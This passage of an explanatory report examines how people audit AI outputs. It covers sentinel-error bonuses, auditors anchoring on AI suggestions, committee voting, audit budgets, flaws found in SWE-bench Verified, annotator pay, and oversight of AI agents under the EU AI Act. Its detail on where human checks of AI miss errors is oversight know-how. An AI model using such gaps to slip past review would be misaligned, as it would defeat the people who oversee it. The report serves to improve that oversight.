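which is highest at *e* = *ρb*. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The company pays the bonus only when an output is a sentinel and the auditor corrects it, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 per output. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the cost is the same whether the AI is wrong on 10% of outputs or 0.1%.

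The 0.25 excludes the auditor's basic fee and the cost of making the sentinels. If the unit is dollars and an expert charges $20 to confirm the right answer for each sentinel, a 5% rate adds $1 per output, four times the expected bonus. The company could save money by using fewer sentinels and a larger bonus. A 1% rate and a $50 bonus produce the same effort for the same expected bonus, and the sentinels cost only $0.20 per output. However, an auditor who judges 100 outputs would have a 37% chance of seeing no sentinels, and people who dislike risk will work less hard for a $50 bonus than for a $10 bonus that is five times as likely.

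The share of sentinels that auditors correct also estimates their detection rate. With 500 sentinels among 10,000 outputs, the estimate would be within about 4.4 percentage points of the true rate 19 times in 20. If auditors corrected half of the sentinels and changed 0.5% of the ordinary outputs, all correctly, the AI's real error rate would be about 1%. Yin and colleagues build a similar correction into their method for estimating averages. In their tests, the method cost about 80% less than the alternatives for an equally precise estimate from an opinion survey, and about 70% less for one from protein data. The tests used real data but simulated auditors, who responded to money as the theory predicts, so the savings depend on whether real auditors do the same.

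In the model, an auditor has to supply the right output to earn the bonus. If auditors only had to flag or pass each output, someone who flagged everything would collect every bonus without reading anything. To prevent this, the company would also have to score auditors on outputs known to be good and deduct something for each false alarm.

### Can auditors recognise a sentinel?

If auditors could spot every sentinel before doing any work, they would correct the sentinels and approve everything else unread. Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make sentinels hard to spot. A company can reuse outputs on which the AI made a mistake that a person later corrected. These look exactly like ordinary AI errors, but there may be few of them, especially if the AI is good. The company can also alter a correct suggestion, for example by changing a date or moving the box around an object in a photograph.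 It can easily make many sentinels this way, but they may look different from the AI's own errors. A change to a number or a box has to be large enough that a careful auditor would object, but small enough that a careless one won't notice.

Disguising sentinels imperfectly weakens the auditor's incentive but doesn't remove it. The auditor's effort on an ordinary output depends on how likely that output seems to be a sentinel. If clues lower that probability from 5% to 4%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Planted errors also don't have to be perfect copies of real ones if finding an error takes much more work than fixing it. In proofreading, for example, an auditor has to read the whole text to find any error, planted or not.

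Planted errors might make people more attentive even without a bonus. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In one experiment, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and collecting more judgments per item did not reduce the group's misses. If the AI's error rate is 1%, adding 5% planted errors makes wrong suggestions about six times as common. However, the paper also found that false alarms rise as targets become more common, which would offset some of the benefit.

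### Auditors who misjudge the AI

The formulas also assume that auditors know how often the AI is wrong and respond sensibly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models what happens when people misjudge the AI. A worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project, and a better AI lets the worker put less into each and complete more of them. If the worker judges the AI correctly, total output rises as the AI improves. A worker who overrates the AI puts in too little effort, and over some range a better AI makes the combined result worse. A worker who underrates it still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

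The same mistake reduces effort under a reward for correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time but auditors believe it is wrong 0.5% of the time, a reward of 50 produces an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The effect should be smaller with sentinels, because the auditor's gain depends on the announced sentinel rate and bonus. Yin and colleagues also simulated auditors who put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and their method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. The method therefore has some protection against misjudging how strongly people respond to money, but not against people who don't respond at all.

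Some evidence suggests that a better AI can make people less careful. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none.

### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a large randomised experiment on how people review AI suggestions. Each of 2,784 online participants saw ten tables from company reports, with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They varied three things at random:

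- Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions, determined each person's score.

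Participants who had to enter a correct value for each suggestion they rejected made fewer rejections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, which would be harmful in a real audit of a good AI, where a missed error usually matters more than an unnecessary correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

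Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no clear difference to how people judged the rest. Their attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the about 1,200 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those more sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The study could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of annotators and point out that AI researchers who review AI outputs may be too trusting.

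The bonus had no consistent effect on any of the measures, but it was a weak incentive. With a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, the average participant could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic fee. Many of the misses also had little to do with effort, because participants didn't understand the rules they needed to apply, and more money can't fix that. They caught 82% of the errors that involved a misread number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

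The experiment doesn't test the contracting paradox directly, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, and people who find errors that often have good reason to keep looking. Trained reviewers can miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

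### Paying people not to rely on the AI

A company might try to solve the problem by rewarding people who work without the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that the usual pay structure makes it rational to lean on an AI too much. Suppose a person earns γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one, and bears a cost λ for working out the answer alone. Accepting the AI's answer pays whenever

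*P*(AI is right) ≥ *P*(person is right) − λ/(γ + β)

With a reward of 6 pence, no penalty, and effort worth 1 penny, the last term is about 0.17. So someone who is right 80% of the time when working alone does better by accepting the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, 60 in each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's guess and its confidence, and could accept the guess or choose an answer themselves.

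| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's guess | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for choosing one's own answer | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for choosing one's own answer when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's guess, but accuracy barely changed. Part of the reason is that some people clicked the button to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's answer. The rate was 45% with the bonus that applied to every photograph and 17% with no bonus. Some of those matches must have been honest, since a person who answers correctly will match the AI whenever it is also correct, but several participants said they did it for the money.

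Holstein and colleagues conclude that a targeted bonus improves accuracy. On photographs that people usually judge better than the AI, accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the bonus. That would be a useful gain, but it is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and the overall gain of one percentage point is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance, despite the paper's very low p-values.

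The change in behaviour is much better established, and it shows the risk of rewarding the wrong action. These participants earned money for not clicking "accept", so they stopped clicking it. A sentinel bonus rewards auditors for correcting a wrong suggestion, which they can't do by copying the AI. However, Yin and colleagues have so far tested their scheme only in simulations.

### Committees that see the same suggestion

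If every member of a committee sees the same AI suggestion, their mistakes are no longer independent. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a suggestion can change a whole committee's decisions. They recruited 410 people to assign themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism", to quotations from community conversations about Covid vaccines and local problems. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

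For the vaccine conversations, people who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. Committees that saw the proposals chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the page displayed them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five members chose was 8% when they saw no suggestions and 38% when the page had already highlighted the labels. People followed the suggestions even when they were told that an AI had made them.

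Showing committees the AI's suggestions can change what a study concludes. Committees found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotations without suggestions and in 19 with them. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's F1 score, measured against the committees' labels, from 0.47 to 0.79. A company that tests its AI against labels that people made with the AI's help is partly comparing the AI with itself.

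The themes are subjective, so Schroeder and colleagues can't say which labels were better. Some suggestions may have reminded people of a theme they had overlooked, but the higher agreement isn't evidence of this, because people who follow the same suggestion will agree whether or not it is right. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found a weaker version of this pattern in video labelling. Annotators with AI suggestions agreed with each other more than those without (0.67 compared with 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they matched a six-person consensus only slightly better (0.64 compared with 0.63).

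A simple calculation shows how much this can harm a majority vote. Suppose an AI suggests a verdict on each item and is right 90% of the time. Auditors who don't see the suggestion are right 80% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. Auditors who see it accept it without checking half the time, and otherwise judge as accurately as those who don't see it.

| Auditors | Correct verdicts, suggestion hidden | Correct verdicts, suggestion shown | AI errors corrected, suggestion hidden | AI errors corrected, suggestion shown |
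|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 92.6% | 98.0% | 26.7% |

Seeing the AI's suggestion makes a single auditor more accurate, which is probably why it looks like a good idea when a company tests it on individuals. It also makes a committee of three slightly more accurate, but it makes larger committees less accurate. When the AI is wrong, each auditor who sees the suggestion is right only 40% of the time, so adding auditors makes the majority more likely to repeat the AI's mistake. The correlation between two auditors' mistakes is about 0.18, so nine auditors are equivalent to only 3.7 independent ones.

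Meanwhile, agreement between two auditors, the usual measure of quality, rises from 68% of items when the suggestion is hidden to 79% when it is shown. A manager who tracks only agreement would conclude that the suggestions had made the audit more reliable. Beck and colleagues criticize earlier studies for using agreement in this way to show that AI-assisted labels were good.

Even a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems if panel members tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million items. When the correlation between their errors was 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000 items, and at 0.5 it happened about once in 66. The simulated advisers represented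 AI models, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

Auditors may also overestimate how much an AI's suggestion adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who neglect the overlap between their own information and the AI's. For example, an auditor might read a news article, see that the AI agrees with it, and feel doubly sure, even though the AI's answer came from the same article.

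### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The obvious remedy is to have auditors judge each item before they see the AI's suggestion. The organisation also has to use that first judgment, because people who are allowed to revise it tend to move towards the AI's answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues demonstrated this in *Confirmation bias* (2025) with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants chose between two answers and stated their confidence. They then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right, and could change their answer. The researchers selected the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

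Participants were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by copying the AI's answers, which were right 75% of the time. The discussion moved people towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong. On average, it multiplied the odds they gave to that answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also showed half of the participants arguments for both answers before the discussion. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in a further analysis they helped when the AI was wrong. Knowing about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference, but the bonus depended on whether an AI could improve by imitating how the participant asked questions, so this is weak evidence about ordinary rewards for accuracy. In a second experiment, people checked AI answers with online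 research and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

These participants lacked the expertise to judge the questions alone, so their first answers would have made poor votes. Judging first makes most sense when auditors can do the task without help. The organisation can then count the AI's suggestion as a separate vote, weighted by its accuracy, without showing it to anyone. In the example above, three auditors would overrule the AI only if all three disagreed with it. The combined verdict would be right 94.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for three auditors who saw the suggestion, and it would correct 51% of the AI's errors instead of 35%. With five auditors, it would be right 96.8% of the time instead of 92.4%, and would correct 74% of the AI's errors instead of 32%. These figures assume that the organisation knows how accurate the AI is, and that the auditors'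 mistakes are independent of the AI's.

Hiding the AI's suggestions means losing the time they would have saved, which depends on the task. Beck and colleagues cite research in which suggestions reduced the time and cost of labelling. But in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the difference, but there was no sign that hiding the suggestions slowed anyone down. Suggestions probably save much more time when auditors would otherwise have to outline every car in a street scene than when the answer is yes or no.

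Suppose judging without the suggestion takes twice as long, and so costs $4 instead of $2. Three such judgments cost $12, as much as six from auditors who see the suggestion. The three auditors would correct 90% of the AI's errors, while a majority vote of auditors who see the suggestion never corrects more than 40%, however many of them vote. The auditors who see the suggestion would still have slightly higher overall accuracy, at about 92%, unless the company added the AI's vote to those of the three who don't.

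A company that can't afford this for every item could hide the AI's suggestion on a random tenth of them, which would raise its costs by about 10%. It could then compare how often auditors disagree with the AI when the suggestion is hidden and when it is shown. In the example, those rates would be 26% and 13%. From a gap like that, the company could conclude that its auditors are approving suggestions they would have rejected on their own.

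## How are audits organised in practice?

An audit involves several steps besides the committee's votes. Suppose the company in the running example wants reliable verdicts on 1,000 of its 10,000 answers to test AI judges against. It picks ten auditors from 20 candidates and pays them $2 per judgment. An expert who charges $100 an hour and spends six minutes on each answer costs $10 per answer.

| Step | What the company pays for | Cost | Error it mainly targets |
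|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A program that draws 1,000 answers | Almost nothing | An unrepresentative set of answers |
| Guidelines | 20 hours of the expert's time | $2,000 | Auditors applying different standards |
| Entry test | 50 expert verdicts, then 20 candidates' time | $2,500 | Auditors who can't do the task |
| Pilot round | Ten auditors judging the same 50 answers | $1,000 | Unclear rules |
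| Overlapping assignments | Two judgments on each answer | $4,000 | One person's slips |
| Hidden checks | 50 gold questions and 222 judgments on them | $944 | Carelessness |
| Adjudication | Expert verdicts on 320 disagreements | $3,200 | Wrong verdicts on disputed answers |
| Feedback | An hour with each auditor, at $50 | $500 | Repeated mistakes |

The audit costs $14,144 in total, or about $14 per answer, and the two votes per answer account for less than a third of that. About $6,000 goes to preparation, which costs the same regardless of how many answers are audited, so auditing all 10,000 answers would cost about $8.70 per answer. The prices are invented, but a budget that counts only votes will be much too low.

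### Preparing the audit

A random sample is the safest choice for estimating an error rate, but it contains few examples of anything rare. If 1% of the answers are medical, a random 1,000 will include about ten of them. The company could deliberately include 100 medical answers and give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference-labelling project at the chip company NVIDIA that sampled some prompts by topic and complexity and others by language. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social media platform X, offers its AI writers posts that users have questioned, so the results don't apply to posts in general.

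Good guidelines replace a vague question with specific ones. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software developers vetted the tasks in a coding test by rating two possible faults in each from 0 to 3. Any task rated 2 or more on either fault was to be removed. A study of opinion needs the opposite approach. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told 3,603 annotators in five countries to follow their own preferences, not an external rubric.

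OpenAI's engineers also carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test every applicant. A test of that length works fairly well. With a pass mark of 35 out of 50, an applicant who is right 80% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, and one who is right 60% of the time has about a 10% chance. The test measures what people can do when they know they are being tested, so the company still needs hidden checks later.

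In the pilot round, every auditor judges the same few answers, and the company rewrites the rules where the auditors disagree. Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten rules, described earlier, more than doubled agreement among trained coders. A pilot also shows what the audit will cost. If pairs of auditors disagree on 45% of answers instead of the expected 32%, the adjudication bill rises from $3,200 to $4,500.

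### Running it

The software should vary which auditors are paired. If the same two people always worked together and were both lenient, they would agree with each other and nobody would notice the leniency. Ten auditors can form 45 pairs, so each pair would share about 22 of the 1,000 answers.

Each auditor answers about 22 gold questions, for 222 judgments in total. For an auditor who is right 80% of the time, that gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, which is small enough to catch someone who is guessing but too large to rank the rest. The company should decide before the audit what score will get an auditor removed. Removals can change the results a great deal, so a manager who chose the cut-off afterwards could use it to get a particular result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping the most inconsistent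 annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Disagreements then go to the expert. This can't correct answers that both auditors get wrong, which would be about 40 of the 680 they agree on if their mistakes are independent. For another $500, the expert could check 50 of those 680 answers at random. Finding about three errors would be consistent with independent mistakes, while finding ten would suggest that the auditors tend to make the same ones.

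Feedback helps auditors stop repeating a mistake, but they also learn the expert's opinions from it, so agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Feedback can also improve the output. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a version of the X system in which raters suggest changes to an AI's draft. The AI rewrites the note and people rate it again, until the note is stably rated helpful or two weeks have passed.

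Finally, the company has to decide how to use the verdicts, because some uses rule out others. Once it has trained a chatbot on the audited answers, it can't use them to test that chatbot.

### Three documented audits

| Audit | Auditors | Votes per output | How the votes combine | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | 93 developers | 3 | The worst rating counts | No figure in the announcement |
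| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Over 6,400 annotators | 3 to 5 | Average of the three closest votes | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after removing outliers |
| Community Notes, 2026 | Volunteers | About 10 to show a note, 5 to reject it | People who usually disagree must both find it helpful | Built into the rule |

**SWE-bench Verified.** SWE-bench gives an AI a real bug report from an open-source Python project and runs hidden tests on its fix. Some bug reports were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI recruited 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks. Each task was reviewed three times, for a total of 5,097 reviews. The developers flagged 38.3% of the descriptions and 61.1% of the tests. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, of which OpenAI published 500.

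OpenAI acknowledged that this rule would discard many sound tasks. That seems reasonable, since losing a sound task does less harm than keeping a broken one, which would distort the results of every model that attempts it. The announcement does not include a cost, but if each review took half an hour at $50 an hour, the reviews alone would have cost about $127,000.

The committee still missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers each reviewed 138 of the published tasks, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another, the tests covered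 three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model had failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole test. But the 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%, partly because three people had checked every task. It seems to have trusted the committee too much.

These figures also limit how accurate the original reviewers could have been, if the later engineers applied the same standard. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 tasks that OpenAI removed were faulty, the committee missed at least 82 of 1,242 faulty tasks, or 6.6%. Three independent reviewers would miss that many only if each caught no more than about 60% of the faults. More likely, they tended to miss the same ones. A reviewer who has one correct fix in mind can easily overlook another that the tests would reject.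 The 2026 engineers had a useful clue, because a strong model kept failing the tasks they reviewed.

The second problem OpenAI found was that the tasks were public and models had seen some of them in training. No committee could have prevented this. For certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

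In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected improvements in coding ability. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. The decision makes sense because the best score had already reached 80.9%, and a model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference project collected people's preferences between two AI answers, in order to train reward models that predict such preferences. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for coding questions. They could search the web but not use a chatbot. They rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two to explain why.

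Each pair received three to five votes, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three that were closest together. They dropped the pair if those three votes differed by more than two points. This removes careless votes, but it can also remove the votes of a minority who judged carefully. Suppose five people vote −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The average of all five is −0.2, close to a tie, but the rule keeps only 1, 1 and 2 and records a slight preference for the second answer.

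The weighted kappa of 0.89 was calculated only from the votes that were kept, so it is a poor measure of how often annotators agreed initially. If five people chose between two options by flipping coins, at least three would always agree, and the kappa for those three would be 1. Reward models trained on the labels scored about ten percentage points higher than the best earlier ones on two standard tests, which is better evidence for the labels.

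The choice of contractor may also have affected the answers. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while Translated's more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors trained people differently, though Translated's questions may also have been easier.

The finished dataset has 40,476 pairs, which required at least 121,000 votes. A typical pair has about 1,000 words to read. At five minutes a vote and $50 an hour, the votes would have cost at least $500,000.

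Other projects mix cheap and expensive auditors. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs and the majority vote decided the result. If both experts disagree with both crowdworkers, the vote is tied, and the count alone can't settle which group is right.

In X's Community Notes program, volunteers write and rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to write notes too, but human ratings decide which ones everyone sees.

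*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the system estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and gives most credit to notes that people with opposing viewpoints call helpful. Suppose 70 raters from one political side all like a note and 30 from the other side all reject it. The note would win a majority vote, but the system treats the split as a sign of partisanship and gives the note little credit.

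Volunteers cost nothing per vote, but their attention is limited. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, too few to be shown. The system therefore limits the notes that raters see. An AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, at least 95% of which must have working links. After that, a writer with a 10% success rate (notes shown minus notes rejected, as a share of the total) may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500.

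The largest AI writer, which Miller and colleagues built at SpaceXAI, also deletes its own notes when early ratings are bad, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, but three unusual raters could cause the deletion of a note that the next ten would have supported.

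Li and Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested their own AI note writer for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. At $2 each, those ratings would have cost about $216,000. Raters of every political leaning liked the AI's notes better on average, but X showed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes.

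Timing probably explains much of the difference. The AI could respond only after enough users had questioned a post, so its notes came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The formula pulls a note's score towards zero when the note has few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

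All these ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that judged 97% of a set of notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate, but that was before AI programs could write notes.

### Pay and working conditions

Expert auditors' pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. If each answer takes six minutes, those rates come to between $2.40 and $30 an answer, so the adjudication in the first table could cost from about $770 to $9,600. The category is broad, and the best-paid jobs may well be harder. Crowdworkers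 cost far less, at about £0.14 a label in the sentiment study described earlier.

An advertised hourly rate doesn't guarantee steady work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language news feature, follows a writer who joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, after seeing an advertisement for work starting at $45 an hour. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her another job, with a training session on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this job too, she worked until she had to sleep. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, lists unpaid training time, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems these workers face.

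These accounts don't measure the effect on labels, but quality could plausibly suffer. Tired or hurried auditors check less, and people who don't know how the company scores them can't correct their mistakes. High turnover also makes the statistical methods less useful. An auditor who leaves after two eight-hour days has made about 400 judgments at the running example's pace. If 40 of those were gold questions, the company knows that person's accuracy only to within about 12 percentage points. It then has to test replacements, which costs $200 in test fees per hire if half the candidates fail. Paying for training and promising a few weeks of work could therefore cost less than it seems.

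### One responsible expert

Many organisations may not need a committee. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator". For example, a psychologist would set the standard for a mental health chatbot, and a lawyer would set it for a tool that analyses contracts. Having one judge avoids conflicting votes and gives the product a consistent standard. The article adds that a company that needs five experts to judge one conversation may be trying to make its product do too much.

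The article is based on experience, not data, but the arithmetic in the running example supports it. An expert who is right 95% of the time could judge all 1,000 answers for $10,000. The committee costs $14,144 and is right 94.4% of the time, even if the expert who settles its disagreements is just as accurate. The committee becomes cheaper only above about 3,200 answers, when its savings per answer add up to more than the cost of preparation. Time may matter sooner, because 10,000 answers would take the expert about six months of full-time work.

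The main danger of relying on one expert is that nobody notices her mistakes. If the company has made a lawyer the judge of its chatbot's tone, her opinion on tone is the standard, but she can still be wrong about a filing deadline or stricter on one day than another. To check for such mistakes, the company could spend $2,000 to show her 100 answers twice and have a second expert judge another 100. The total cost would still be lower than the committee's.

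hamel.dev makes an exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures. One expert is also a poor choice when the aim is to learn how far people disagree.

### When the AI acts by itself

Everything so far assumes that the AI produces an output and people then judge it. But an AI agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out, and it may edit files or spend money along the way. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026) that checking an agent's work afterwards is necessary but not enough.

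A biology laboratory testing AI agents asked one to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to average, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team found the mistake only when it examined the agent's steps. Auditors who saw only the final numbers would have passed it, however many there were.

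Reading the steps an AI agent took is expensive. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading the messages takes about half an hour, which costs $25 at $50 an hour, while checking the answer costs $2. They also warn against asking the agent to explain its work, because the explanation may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

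Passi and Singh also recommend setting limits before the agent starts, such as which files it may open, and watching for a few important signs while it works. For example, one researcher in the laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate when a fly walks, so a glance at the plot could show that something had gone wrong. They also want organisations to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent, so that supervisors don't simply take the blame when it fails.

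The fruit-fly case supports only part of this argument, since a review after the fact did catch the mistake once people looked at the method as well as the result. The case for acting earlier is stronger when an agent can do something irreversible, such as deleting data, because even a perfect review afterwards would be too late. An organisation could have two people approve those few actions in advance and audit a sample of the rest.

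### What the law requires

EU law will require a committee of at least two people in one situation, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, for example from their faces or voices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

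The rule has a large exception for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The European Commission's *Recital 17* also excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face recognition that unlocks a phone. The Commission lists finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive among the uses the rule covers.

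The requirement isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to National Law Review. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, confirms that the requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

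This is a unanimity rule, which protects people from false matches but also rejects some true ones. If each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But both verifiers know what the system has suggested. If each accepts its match without checking half the time, as in the previous section's example, each confirms 60% of false matches and the pair confirms 36%. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a passage of the Act that allows one of the two to be the system's operator, who may be the one most used to trusting it.

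For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not specify how many people must oversee them. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, by people who can override or stop the system and who are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It sets no minimum detection rate, even for the two verifiers. An organisation that wants to know whether they catch false matches will have to insert some deliberately and count how many they detect.
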